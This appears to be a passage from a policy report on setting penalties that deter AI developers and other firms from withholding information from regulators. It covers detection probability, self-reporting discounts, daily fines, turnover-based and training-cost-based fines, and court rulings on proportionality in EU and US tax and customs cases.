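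The argument for very high fines assumes that authorities will impose them. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is severe. According to Admati and colleagues, authorities also hold back because a large corporate fine can hurt employees, customers and other bystanders. Firms will base their decisions on the fine they expect, which may be far below the maximum. The European Commission fined General Electric about a twentieth of what the law allowed for misleading it. A developer that expected the same treatment under a €600 million ceiling would expect a fine of €30 million. At p = 0.2, that would lead it to disclose only secrets that cost up to €7.5 million to disclose.

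Audits raise p, the chance that a withheld result comes to light. Suppose that this chance is 5% without audits, and that the regulator audits one model in ten at random, with an 80% chance of finding the result if it looks. If the two chances are independent, p rises from 5% to about 12.6%, and the smallest penalty that makes disclosure worthwhile falls from 19 times D to about seven times D.

Insiders can reveal information that an audit would miss. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. More than 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. The sample contains only people whose tips succeeded, so it does not show how many others stayed quiet. Beri and Baker recommend legal protection, anonymous reporting and rewards, perhaps 10–30%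 of the sanction, as in US financial regulation. Because such rewards grow with the fine, they would make p depend on F. A well-paid engineer might risk a career for €60 million, which is 10% of a €600 million fine, but is less likely to do so for €100,000, which is 10% of a €1 million fine.

### Discounts for firms that report first

A regulator can also encourage disclosure by reducing fines for firms that come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) calculated the size of the reduction in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose that breaking a safety rule carries a fine of €10 million and the authority catches one violator in five. A violator that stays silent expects to pay €2 million on average, so it will confess if the fine for a confessed violation is €2 million or less. At €2 million, the rule deters as well as before, because breaking it costs the same on average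 whether or not the firm confesses.

The authority gains because it does not have to investigate firms that confess. Suppose 30 out of 100 firms have broken the rule. If the authority inspects a fifth of all firms, it carries out 20 inspections and finds about six violators. If a lower fine for confessing leads all 30 to come forward, the authority inspects only a fifth of the remaining 70, or 14 firms. Violators that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a smaller, certain fine instead of risking a larger one.

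In this model the self-reporting discount has to be at least 1 − p, which is 80% at p = 0.2 but only 20% at p = 0.8. The discount should therefore be much larger for a firm that confesses before anyone suspects it than for one that confesses once the authority has strong evidence. Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts are often modest even when detection is unlikely. US customs law is more generous: according to Great Lakes Customs Law's *The Prior Disclosure Playbook*, an importer that reports its own violation in time generally pays only interest on the unpaid duties, while undisclosed gross negligence can bring a penalty of four times those duties.

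A discount on the fine for promptly reported incidents also reduces the penalty needed to deter withholding. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer €150 million (a €100 million fine and €50 million from delay). If the probability of detection is p = 0.2, the penalty for withholding, F, must be at least €600 million. If the developer is fined only €20 million for an incident it reports promptly, disclosure costs €70 million. A developer caught withholding would still pay the full €150 million plus F, so the condition becomes 0.2 × (150 + F) ≥ 70. The €80 million discount therefore lowers the minimum F by €400 million, to €200 million.

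A single discount will not persuade every firm to confess, and the firms that hide things best are the least likely to accept it, because they know they are unlikely to be caught. In the example with the €10 million fine, a firm that puts its own detection probability at 5% expects to pay €500,000 if it stays silent, so it will not confess if that means paying €2 million. Kaplow and Shavell list a low chance of being caught among the reasons why people do not report themselves, along with ignorance of what they have done.

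Admati and colleagues object that discounts can increase harm. In their model, a company profits from a harmful activity over several periods, with a 40% chance of detection in each, and the fine grows with its accumulated profits. At a relatively high fine rate with no discount, the company never confesses, and the expected harm is 7.9 in the model's units. With a 50% discount, it does more harm in each period and confesses in the third, and the expected harm rises to 9.2. A 90% discount raises it to 11.6. At low fine rates, the same discounts reduce harm slightly.

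The two papers are compatible. Kaplow and Shavell set the confessor's fine equal to the average cost of staying silent, so breaking the rule becomes no cheaper. In the model of Admati and colleagues, detection is eventually certain, and a large discount makes the activity more profitable than before. In practice, a regulator has to guess the probability of detection to set the right discount. Guessing too low makes the event itself cheaper, and guessing too high leaves firms silent. The results on compliance programmes also suggest that regulators should require audits rather than offer lower fines in exchange for them. When a company raises its detection probability from 40% to 60% in exchange for a 40% discount, expected harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7. If the law requires the same improvement without a discount, expected harm falls to 5.1.

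### Daily penalties and late confessions

A daily penalty can make confessing more expensive every day, even though it seems to solve the problem of small fines. Gulia (2023), a lawyer who advises on employee benefits, calculated that the US penalty of $2,586 a day for a missing benefit-plan report reaches about $1 million after a year and three weeks.

Suppose a report is due today, making it will cost the firm €50 million, and the penalty for delay is €1 million a day. An audit a year from now has a 20% chance of discovering the omission. If it does, the firm will lose €415 million, which is the original €50 million plus 365 days of penalties. Silence therefore costs €83 million on average, so the firm should report today.

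Now suppose the firm misses the deadline because a manager withheld the result. On day 33, confessing costs €50 million plus €33 million in daily penalties, which equals the average cost of silence. From day 34 silence is cheaper, so the daily penalty that encouraged the firm to report on time now discourages it from reporting at all. If a new manager finds the result on day 100, confessing would cost €150 million, while silence would still cost €83 million on average.

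Ending the daily charge when a firm confesses fixes this only if the law also reduces the sum that has already built up. In the example, the charge already ends on the day the firm confesses, and the firm stays silent anyway. Cancelling the whole sum would let the firm wait until the day before the audit and confess for €50 million. A better rule would charge a low daily rate to firms that confess and the full rate to firms that the regulator catches. At a low rate of €90,000 a day, confessing costs just under €83 million even on the last day, so it is always cheaper than silence, and confessing early is always cheaper than confessing late. The low rate should be lower still if firms think the audit is likely to miss them.

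Existing rules do not always penalize late disclosure less than failure to disclose. Under the US export-filing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), an exporter that files late faces a penalty of up to $1,100 a day, with a maximum of $10,000, and an exporter that never files faces the same maximum. After ten days a late filing counts as a failure to file, whether or not the government has noticed, so an exporter that discovers its mistake in the third week has little to gain from correcting it.

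Officials can soften such rules case by case. When companies complete a merger without the required notification, the US Federal Trade Commission may seek a penalty for every day of the violation or send a letter saying that it will take no action. This discretion gives a firm a reason to come forward only if it trusts the agency to be lenient. A firm could more easily rely on a published discount when calculating whether to disclose.

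### Firms that cannot pay and managers who do not

A firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up with assets of €500 million holds a secret that would cost €200 million to disclose. At p = 0.2 the formula requires a penalty of €800 million, but a discovered start-up loses at most €500 million in total, so silence costs it no more than €100 million on average. No fine will make it report unless the regulator raises p to at least 40%.

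Admati and colleagues add that companies can borrow heavily or use bankruptcy to limit their losses from a fine. They mention a proposal to make companies pay fines by issuing new shares, which would put the cost on shareholders and spare employees and creditors. The proposal might suit an AI developer whose shares are worth much more than its cash, but not one that the scandal has ruined.

The condition also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but in practice a few managers decide. Suppose concealment would cost the company €10 million more than disclosure on average. A manager who owns 0.1% of the shares would bear €10,000 of that. If her €2 million bonus depends on releasing the model on time, she will probably conceal the result, even though the other shareholders would bear the rest of the cost.

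In the model of Admati and colleagues, fining managers personally can deter more strongly than fining the company. But the company can cancel the effect by promising to pay the fine, and such promises are common in executives' contracts. Delaware law forbids companies to cover managers' fines for deliberate crimes, but the ban applies only after a final court judgment, and such judgments are rare. Companies find it harder to protect managers from prison, so Admati and colleagues favour criminal liability for leaders in serious cases, though they acknowledge that convictions are difficult to obtain. For withheld information, a more modest step would be to make a named executive sign each report, so that person would find it harder to claim ignorance.

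### Reports that nobody needs

A strict rule already encourages developers to report every anomaly, and a very high penalty strengthens the effect. Suppose a developer notices an odd test result and is unsure whether the law requires a report, which would cost €100,000 in staff time. If the penalty is €1 million and p = 0.2, reporting is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that the law requires it. If the penalty is €600 million, reporting is worthwhile when that chance is more than about 1 in 1,200.

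Polinsky and Shavell explain that if a rule punishes only those who fall short of a clear standard, a higher fine does no harm, because anyone can avoid it by meeting the standard. But if the authorities sometimes make mistakes, firms may spend too much on protecting themselves. Kaplow and Shavell likewise accept that lower sanctions may be right when an authority can wrongly punish the innocent. An unclear disclosure duty has the same effect as mistakes by the authorities, since a firm that judged in good faith that a result was not reportable may learn years later that officials disagree.

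A precise definition of what firms must report therefore allows a higher penalty. So does a lower fine for honest misjudgements, although firms that lied will also claim to have misjudged. Too many reports can also weaken deterrence. Officials who are busy reviewing harmless anomalies have less time for audits, and as the probability of detection, p, falls, the penalty needed to make firms disclose serious problems rises.

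## Flat sums, daily sums and percentages: choosing the base

In principle, the penalty for breaching a disclosure duty should rise with D, the cost of disclosure, but usually only the firm knows D. Lawmakers therefore choose a fixed amount or a percentage of something they can observe, such as sales, undeclared money, tax saved or the cost of training a model. Each follows D fairly closely for some firms and poorly for others.

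### Flat sums

A flat sum is the easiest penalty to apply. Officials don't need to examine a firm's accounts, firms can look up the penalty in advance, and lawyers have little to dispute on appeal. It suits routine filings, where disclosure costs every firm about the same.

A flat sum works badly when the stakes vary. Ofcom fined 4chan a flat £20,000 for not providing its assessment of the risks from illegal content and its qualifying worldwide revenue, the sales figure used to calculate maximum fines under the UK's Online Safety Act. The maximum is £18 million or 10% of that revenue, whichever is higher, so the fine was at most about 0.11% of what the law allowed.

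The sum may have been reasonable for a small website, but Ofcom could not check it against 4chan's revenue because the company had not supplied the figure. Any penalty based on turnover has this weakness, since a firm can withhold its turnover figure too. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", partly addresses this problem. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5*, a firm that fails to supply the information needed to decide whether it is a gatekeeper risks a fine of up to 1% of worldwide turnover. A law could go further and let the regulator make a high estimate of turnover when a firm withholds the figure, which would give a firm with low sales a reason to prove it.

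A flat sum per violation is the same however serious the breach, so a developer that files 50 trivial reports late would pay 50 times as much as one that hides a single alarming test result.

### Daily sums

A daily penalty grows with the length of the delay, and officials use it mainly to force an answer. Under EU competition law, the European Commission can impose up to 5% of a firm's average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with a formal demand. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has the same ceiling. A firm with an annual turnover of €30 billion could owe about €4.1 million a day. At the maximum rates, the daily payments exceed the one-off fine of 1% of annual turnover after 73 days, and a full year of refusal costs 5% of annual turnover.

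A daily penalty works when the regulator knows what is missing and can set a date for its delivery. If nobody outside the company knows that a test result exists, no official will set a date. A law can start the charge automatically on the day the report was due, but the accumulated sum may then discourage a late confession, for example from a manager who finds an old result on day 100.

A limit on the number of days brings back the weakness of a flat sum. Once Ofcom's daily charge against 4chan reached its 60-day limit, another day of silence added nothing to the penalty. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in 2026 Ofcom set a daily rate of £200, again for at most 60 days, to apply if the site still had no suitable risk assessment by 2 April. The most this could add was £12,000. By then 4chan had shown that it would rather fight than comply. It sued Ofcom in a US federal court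 in August 2025, according to the law firm Katten.

### Percentages of turnover

Lawmakers like to base fines on turnover because it appears in audited accounts and grows with the size of the firm. The main EU laws use it for both withholding information and the underlying offence, but at very different rates. Mondaq's *Comparative Guides* gives the ceilings in competition law as 10% of worldwide turnover for an antitrust infringement and 1% for false or incomplete information, refused inspections and broken seals. The Digital Services Act requires national authorities to have corresponding ceilings of 6% and 1%, according to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*.

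The gap matters when the missing information would prove the offence. If a company holds emails that would bring it a cartel fine of 10% of turnover, and the penalty for withholding them is another 1%, then by the deterrence condition it is worth handing them over only if the chance of discovery is at least 10/11, or about 91%. With ceilings of 6% and 1%, the chance must still be about 86%. Actual fines are often well below both ceilings, but the result is the same if both fall in the same proportion.

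One reason for a lower rate is that a careless omission is less serious than a cartel, and another is that a company caught doing both can be fined for both. Where officials already know that the emails exist, the daily penalty also closes the gap, since two years of refusal would add 10% of turnover. The 1% fine is weakest when no one suspects that the documents exist. The Commission has also used it sparingly. Its first fine for an incomplete answer in an antitrust investigation came in the Eurofield case of September 2025 (HSF Kramer, 2025), more than twenty years after the EU adopted the rule.

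Economists object to turnover for a different reason, its effect on prices. Vasiliki Bageri, Yannis Katsoulacos and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, found that a cartel expecting a fine on its revenue will set higher prices than it otherwise would, because raising the price reduces sales and therefore the expected fine.

Suppose a cartel sells 100 − P units at a price of P euros, and each unit costs €18 to make. Its profit is highest at a price of €59. If it expects to lose 10% of its revenue in fines, it keeps 90 cents of every euro of sales, so it sets its price as if each unit cost €20, and the best price becomes €60. A fine on profit would leave the price at €59, because the price that maximises profit also maximises 90% of profit.

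This effect is tiny for withholding penalties. A 1% fine with a one-in-five chance of detection costs 0.2% of revenue on average, which would raise the price in the example by about two cents. The paper's point about profit margins is more relevant. Suppose two firms each have an annual turnover of €1 billion, and one makes a profit of €20 million reselling computing capacity while the other makes €400 million from software. A 1% fine would take half of the reseller's annual profit and 2.5% of the software company's.

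Turnover also depends on how a company divides itself into legal entities. A conglomerate that sells phones and advertising is fined a percentage of those sales for withholding information about its AI models, and it could reduce the base by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. Regulators can prevent this by counting the turnover of the whole group, as the CMA did with Euro Car Parks.

### Worldwide or local sales

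A fine based on worldwide turnover can look excessive in a country where the firm sells little. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over the early months of ChatGPT. That was 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover for 2023, which Garante (2024) gives as $1.029 billion, or about €948 million. OpenAI responded that the fine was "nearly twenty times the revenue we made in Italy during the relevant period", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*.

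OpenAI's comparison implies Italian revenue of a little over €750,000, but it uses a different period as well as a different territory. The Garante dated most of the violations from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023. If those four months are the relevant period, ChatGPT was free for half of them, because OpenAI did not sell subscriptions until February 2023. At 1.58% of €750,000, the fine would have been about €12,000, or less than one cent for each of the 1.8 million people in Italy who used ChatGPT in March 2023.

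Only €320,000 of the Garante's €15 million fine on OpenAI was for withholding information. OpenAI had not notified the Garante of a data breach in March 2023, which the authority judged a minor violation. The breach potentially affected 440 Italian users and was caused by a fault in an open-source library. OpenAI had repaired it quickly and notified another authority, though one without jurisdiction. Another €5.68 million was for failing to carry out a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered, and €9 million was for three linked violations: no proven legal basis for using personal data in training, an inadequate privacy notice and no age checks. The penalty for the unreported breach was about 0.03% of worldwide turnover, so a very large base need not produce a very large fine if officials can vary the rate.

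On 18 March 2026, Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI, including the fine, because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. EU privacy law gives cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main European establishment. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine, and the court held that the Italian case should have moved to Ireland then. The judge did not rule on OpenAI's challenge to the amount. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged violations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

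EU medicines law has used a smaller base than worldwide turnover. Under *Chapter III Infringement Procedure* of a 2007 regulation, a company that ignores or misleads an inquiry can be fined up to 0.5% of its EU turnover. A drug company with worldwide turnover of €30 billion, including €6 billion in the EU, would face a maximum fine of €30 million under this rule, compared with €300 million under a rule of 1% of worldwide turnover.

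The case for basing fines on local sales is strongest when many countries fine a firm for withholding the same information. If a developer withholds one test result from twenty governments and each fines it 1% of worldwide turnover, it pays 20% of that turnover in total. The EU prevents this among its own members by having a single lead authority, and the Italian fine was overturned under that rule. Countries outside such an arrangement could reduce their fines by what the firm has already paid elsewhere.

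But local sales are a poor base for penalties for withholding information. A developer deciding whether to report an alarming result weighs the delay to its worldwide sales, so D is a worldwide figure. A penalty based on local sales would also be almost nothing in a country that hosts a developer's laboratory but few of its customers, and that country's regulator may be best placed to inspect the laboratory.

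### The undeclared amount

Customs and financial-reporting laws often base the penalty on the undeclared sum. The penalty then depends on how much was hidden, not on the size of the firm, and the regulator can calculate it from the amount discovered alone. A traveller who hides €200,000 pays twice as much as one who hides €100,000.

The undeclared amount is a poor measure of what a person gains by hiding it. At a rate of 50%, a person who fails to declare €100,000 of savings on which she has already paid tax owes €50,000, the same as someone who conceals €100,000 obtained by fraud. This mismatch is why penalties on undeclared foreign bank accounts have produced so many disputes about proportionality.

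Most safety information has no amount that could be multiplied to set a penalty. A regulator could count the users affected by an incident, but a test result that shows a dangerous capability may have affected nobody yet.

### Tax saved: the history of section 6707A

A penalty based on the benefit from silence should follow D most closely. US tax law adopted this base after a flat sum failed badly.

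In 2004 Congress added section 6707A to the tax code to expose abusive tax shelters. Taxpayers had to report their part in certain kinds of transaction on a special form. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the original penalty for failing to report a "listed" transaction, one the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had identified as tax avoidance, was $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company. For other reportable transactions, the penalties were $10,000 and $50,000.

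The section 6707A penalty did not depend on whether the taxpayer had saved any tax. *Updated Interim Guidance on IRC Section 6707A Penalty* (Claybough, Hicks and Kay, 2011), the IRS's instructions to its staff, adds that the law has no exception for taxpayers with a reasonable excuse and that the IRS cannot cancel the penalty for a listed transaction.

Congress aimed these penalties at large corporations, but many of those who paid were small businesses that had bought pension or benefit plans from insurance brokers. The Small Business Council of America's *SBCA Requests Immediate Enactment of HR 4068*, a lobbying paper, compares two companies that each miss three years of reports. A large corporation owes $600,000. A small company with five shareholders, taxed through its owners, owes the same $600,000, and each shareholder owes another $300,000, for a total of $2.1 million. In one case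 the council describes, the IRS charged $100,000 to each of a Utah businessman's six children, the youngest of whom was eight. In another, a couple in Hawaii faced $1.2 million in penalties over transactions that had reduced their tax by $6,812. Some owners filed the form with their tax returns but didn't send a second copy to the IRS's tax-shelter office, and the IRS treated them as if they had disclosed nothing.

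The council chose its cases to win votes, but officials reached similar conclusions. In 2008 the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the IRS, pointed out that even the penalty for proven civil fraud is capped at 75% of the unpaid tax, while people who owed no additional tax could face penalties of $300,000 a year under section 6707A. Accounting Today reported that the Treasury's inspector general found the penalty was substantially higher than the extra tax assessed by auditors in most cases. In July 2009, at the request of Congress, the IRS stopped collecting the penalty.

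In 2010 Congress replaced the flat penalty with one equal to 75% of the reduction in tax that the transaction produced. The change also covered penalties the IRS had assessed since the start of 2007. The old flat sums became maximums, and Congress added a minimum of $5,000 for individuals and $10,000 for everyone else.

Because of these limits, the penalty for a company in a listed transaction equals 75% of the tax saved only if that saving is between about $13,000 and $267,000. The minimum applies below that range and the maximum above it. A corporation that saves $50 million in tax through an undisclosed shelter owes $200,000, or 0.4% of the saving. The reform spared small firms ruinous penalties but left the penalty for hiding the largest shelters about as low as before.

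Even without a ceiling, 75% is too low to make disclosure pay when detection is unlikely. If telling the IRS costs the taxpayer the whole tax saving, the deterrence condition requires a detection probability of at least 57%. (Other penalties for underpaid tax can add to the cost of being caught.)

The benefit also has to be measurable. In *Yari v. Commissioner*, which Procedurally Taxing discusses, the US Tax Court had to decide for the first time how to calculate the reduction in tax. Claybough and colleagues describe a larger gap, which affects partnerships and similar businesses. These usually pay no income tax because their profits pass to the owners, so there is no tax benefit to take a percentage of. They pay the $10,000 minimum penalty, however large the transaction.

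A regulator would find the benefit even harder to measure for an AI developer. It would have to estimate what a six-month delay would have cost, using the developer's own sales forecasts. The method is more practical once the model has been on sale while the developer withheld the information, because its revenue is then known.

### Training cost

A developer spends heavily on training before it sells anything, so regulators can base a penalty on training cost even when turnover is zero. Training cost may also track the developer's loss from a delayed release better than a flat sum does, since delaying a model that cost €1 billion probably loses the developer more than delaying one that cost €10 million. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have capped the penalty for a first violation of the most serious kind at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, priced at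 average market rates for cloud computing. Using market rates would have prevented a company with its own chips from reporting an artificially low figure.

The hard part is deciding which computing counts. If a developer spends €1 billion on the final run and €2 billion on experiments and failed attempts, a 10% penalty is €100 million if only the final run counts and €300 million if everything does. Training cost is also an unreliable measure of danger. A competitor might build an equally capable model for €50 million by training it on the outputs of an existing one, and it would owe only €5 million for hiding the same test result. Like 4chan's revenue, the figure comes from the firm's own records, although officials can check it against cloud invoices and chip purchases.

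### Four developers and five formulas

The table applies five formulas to four invented developers that each spent €1 billion on a training run. It treats each result as the actual penalty, not a ceiling.

| Developer | Flat €1 million | 1% of turnover | Higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million | 10% of training run | €1 million a day for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue, €10 billion raised | €1 million | €0 | €15 million | €100 million | €60 million |
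| Turnover of €600 million | €1 million | €6 million | €18 million | €100 million | €60 million |
| Turnover of €30 billion | €1 million | €300 million | €900 million | €100 million | €60 million |
| Turnover of €400 billion | €1 million | €4 billion | €12 billion | €100 million | €60 million |

Suppose each developer holds a test result that would cost €100 million to disclose, and the detection probability is 20%. The penalty must then be at least €400 million.

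For the developer with a turnover of €400 billion, both turnover formulas are more than enough. The other three are negligible. The flat €1 million, for example, equals less than 80 seconds of its sales. But at a fixed 3% of turnover, the penalty for a late form would be €12 billion, twelve times the cost of the training run.

The developer with a turnover of €30 billion would disclose only under the 3% formula. The 1% formula falls €100 million short of the amount needed to make it disclose, and a penalty based on training cost would equal a third of 1% of its turnover.

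For the developer with a turnover of €600 million, a penalty would have to reach €400 million to work, and no formula produces one that large. The penalties that ignore turnover are already heavy for this developer. The daily sum would take a tenth of its annual sales, and the penalty based on training cost would take a sixth. Because a €400 million penalty would take two-thirds of a year's sales, a regulator would do better to raise the chance of detection through audits.

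The developer without revenue could easily pay €400 million out of the €10 billion it has raised, but it faces the lowest penalties in the table. The 1% formula costs it nothing. If it spends its money over two years, at nearly €14 million a day, the €15 million minimum equals about one day's costs. *Article 99* of the EU AI Act (2024), which covers false information to national authorities, has a similar fallback of €7.5 million alongside its 1% ceiling. A daily penalty based on turnover would also be zero, so a daily penalty would have to be set in euros to affect this developer. The penalty based on training cost is the highest, at €100 million, but even that makes disclosure worthwhile only for secrets that would cost the developer up to €25 million to disclose.

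Lawmakers could instead use money raised, market valuation or annual spending as the base for such firms. Money raised is easy to establish but may be gone by the time the regulator imposes a fine. A private company's valuation can be out of date because it often comes from the last funding round. Annual spending seems the most workable, because it appears in the accounts and a developer cannot train a large model without it. For a firm spending €5 billion a year, a 1% penalty would be €50 million, and a €400 million penalty would require a rate of 8%.

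A law could apply its percentage to turnover or spending, whichever is higher. It would also have to say which year counts. EU laws usually use the year before the decision, so a developer with no sales last year and €5 billion this year would count as having no turnover. Using the year with the highest figure between the breach and the decision would remove that advantage.

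## When courts find a fixed-rate penalty disproportionate

If lawmakers fix a penalty's rate in the law, officials cannot correct a harsh result, and the person penalized may ask a court to do it. Most of these disputes come from customs and tax law, where the penalty is often a percentage of undeclared money. European and American judges apply different tests, but they have objected to some of the same features of fixed-rate penalties.

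### Two tests of proportionality

EU law often creates a disclosure duty and lets each member state choose the penalty, provided it is "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". *Robert Michal Chmielewski v Nemzeti Adó- és Vámhivatal* (2015), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out what this requires. The penalty must suit the law's aim, so it must be likely to discourage the breach. It must go no further than the aim requires, which rules out a harsh penalty where a milder one would work. Its severity must also match the seriousness of the breach.

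The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines". The Supreme Court first set the test for excess in United States v. Bajakajian (1998), holding that a punitive payment is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. The clause covers only payments that serve at least partly as punishment. Since 2019 it has applied to the states as well as the federal government.

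The American test is easier for a government to pass. In the EU, a €5 million fine can be challenged as going further than necessary if a €4 million fine would deter the firm just as well. An American judge would not ask whether a smaller fine would deter the firm equally well, and would probably uphold either one.

### Undeclared cash at the EU border

Travellers who carry €10,000 or more in cash into or out of the EU must declare it. In August 2012 Robert Chmielewski entered Hungary from Serbia with cash worth €147,492 and did not declare it. Hungarian law set the fine at 10% of the cash for sums up to €20,000, 40% for sums up to €50,000 and 60% above that, so he owed 24.5 million forints, or roughly €88,000. Because each rate applied to the whole sum, carrying €50,001 instead of €50,000 would have raised the fine from €20,000 to just over €30,000.

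The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the 60% rate broke EU law, but it approved most of the penalty's design. It accepted in principle a fine that rises with the undeclared amount. It rejected the European Commission's argument that officials must consider the circumstances of each case, holding that member states may choose a simple and efficient penalty that ignores intention and repeat offending.

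The judges held that 60% was more than necessary because the fine punished only the failure to declare the cash, not any crime that might lie behind it. Hungary could have imposed a smaller fine and held the cash while officials checked where it came from, but its law did not provide for this. By the same reasoning, a safety regulator that suspects a developer's silence hides something worse should investigate that suspicion separately rather than increase the fine for silence.

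In 2018 the Court rejected a similar Spanish law, even though it set a maximum rate instead of a fixed one and officials could choose a lower fine. Agence Europe's *Court clarifies level of sanction applicable in event of infringement* describes the case of Lu Zheng, who was flying from Gran Canaria to Hong Kong in 2014 with €92,900 in his luggage. The law allowed a fine of up to twice the undeclared amount, and Spain fined him €91,900.

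The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights, has also ruled for travellers. According to ECHRCaseLaw's *The confiscation of all the undeclared cash of a passenger*, Ukraine took €31,000 that a Czech traveller had borrowed from a bank. The court found that this violated his property rights because the Ukrainian courts had ignored the lawful source of the money and his lack of intent. In *Saquetti Iglesias v. Spain* (2020), the traveller had been fined €153,800, almost all the money he was carrying. The court found that Spain had violated the Convention because nobody had considered whether the fine was proportionate and he had no right of appeal.

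### Spain's Form 720

Spain required residents to declare their foreign property, bank accounts, securities and insurance on a document called Form 720 (Modelo 720). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *National legislation requiring Spanish tax residents to declare their overseas assets* (2022) lists what could follow if the form was missing, incomplete or late:

- The tax office treated the value of the assets as untaxed income, in practice with no time limit.
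- It added a fine of 150% of the tax on that income.
- It also charged €5,000 for each missing or false item of data, with a minimum of €10,000 and no maximum.

At an income tax rate of 40%, the owner of an undeclared €100,000 account would owe €40,000 in tax and a €60,000 fine, which together equal the whole account. With a higher tax rate or the added per-item charges, the owner would owe more than the account held. Courthouse News reported that a retired taxi driver who had worked in Switzerland was fined €442,000 for late paperwork on savings of €340,000.

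In January 2022 the Court held that all three consequences were disproportionate restrictions on the free movement of capital. It accepted the duty to declare, because tax offices know less about assets abroad than about those at home. It criticised the 150% rate for being very high and for "not being expressed as a ceiling rate", and noted that failing to file was enough to trigger it. The charges per item were far above Spain's fines for similar domestic failures, and their total had no cap. The Court did not accept Spain's argument that officials set the fines case by case.

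The law appeared to offer a discount for self-reporting. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Kingdom of Spain* (2022) records that a person who filed late, but before the tax office asked, paid €100 per item instead of €5,000, with a minimum of €1,500. However, the 150% fine also applied to late filers, so anyone who reported a missed form would have saved a few thousand euros while risking a fine larger than that saving.

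### Tax errors that cost the treasury nothing

Tibor Farkas bought a mobile hangar at an online auction run by the Hungarian tax authority. The seller added value added tax (VAT) to the invoice and paid it to the treasury. Under Hungarian rules, Farkas should have accounted for the tax himself, so the authority said he owed about €2,400 and fined him half of that. The treasury had lost nothing, and nobody suspected fraud.

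In *Farkas* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union approved the Hungarian scheme in principle because the 50% rate was only a default. Officials could reduce or cancel the fine in exceptional circumstances after considering the size of the debt, how it arose, and the seriousness and frequency of the taxpayer's misconduct. But the Court thought 50% was too high for an administrative error that involved no loss or fraud, and left the final decision to the Hungarian judge.

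Four years later, a court also found a much lower rate disproportionate. Grupa Warzywna, a Polish company, bought a building at a price that included VAT and claimed the tax back. But the sale was exempt because the parties had not filed the joint declaration needed to opt for VAT. Because the company corrected its return after an audit, its penalty fell from 30% to 20% of the excess refund it had claimed. Polish law allowed no further reduction except for minor errors.

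In *Grupa Warzywna Sp. z o.o. v Dyrektor Izby Administracji Skarbowej we Wrocławiu* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union objected to a 20% penalty because it applied equally to honest misreadings that cost the state nothing and to cases with no such excuse. Officials could not adjust the amount to reflect the difference.

The European Court of Justice has upheld fixed-percentage fines when tax was unpaid. Andersen's *ECJ allows proportional VAT fines* reports that in 2023 the Court allowed a Belgian fine of 20% of the VAT due for failing to declare and pay it, subject to a check by the Belgian judge. That year the Court also accepted a Hungarian fine of 50% of unpaid customs duty where the importer had misstated the origin of its goods, according to PwC's *ECJ confirms customs fine corresponding to 50% of the shortfall*.

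### The American cases

In 1994 Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash. Taking that much out of the United States is legal, but travelers must report any sum above $10,000. When inspectors told him about the rule, he admitted to carrying only $15,000. Federal law required him to forfeit all of the money. The trial judge found that the money was lawful and that Bajakajian was taking it abroad to repay a debt, and ordered him to forfeit $15,000 and pay a $5,000 fine. The government appealed, seeking the rest of the money.

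The Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to allow the full forfeiture. The majority noted that the offence was a failure to report, unconnected with any other crime, and that the sentencing guidelines capped the fine at $5,000, about a seventieth of the forfeiture. If nobody had caught Bajakajian, the government would have lost only the information that the money had left the country. The majority also denied that the sum forfeited measured the seriousness of the offence, because he had not done 30 times as much harm as a drug dealer who hides $12,000.

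That passage would help a firm that withholds a test result less than it helped Bajakajian, although in both situations the government loses only information. The information in his case was worth little, because the money was lawful and he was free to export it. A safety regulator that never sees a test result loses its chance to act on it. The Supreme Court also left the $15,000 forfeiture in place, so the lack of a financial loss limited the penalty but did not rule one out.

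Later American cases concern foreign bank accounts. A person whose foreign accounts together exceed $10,000 must report them to the Treasury each year. Alexandru Bittner filed five annual reports late, covering 272 accounts. The IRS charged the maximum of $10,000 for each account, or $2.72 million. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the law allowed $10,000 for each report, so the most he could owe was $50,000. The ruling interpreted the statute and did not apply the Eighth Amendment, but the drafting lesson is the same as in Spain, because the choice of what to count changed the penalty by a factor of 54.

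If a person deliberately or recklessly fails to report, the most the IRS may charge rises to half of the balance or $100,000 per account, whichever is greater. The IRS charged Monica Toth, who was in her eighties, $2.1 million, half the balance of a Swiss account that came from her father. A federal appeals court held that the Excessive Fines Clause didn't apply because the penalty was not tied to any criminal punishment. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in January 2023. Justice Gorsuch dissented, noting that the government had not based the penalty on any loss and had meant it to punish her and deter others.

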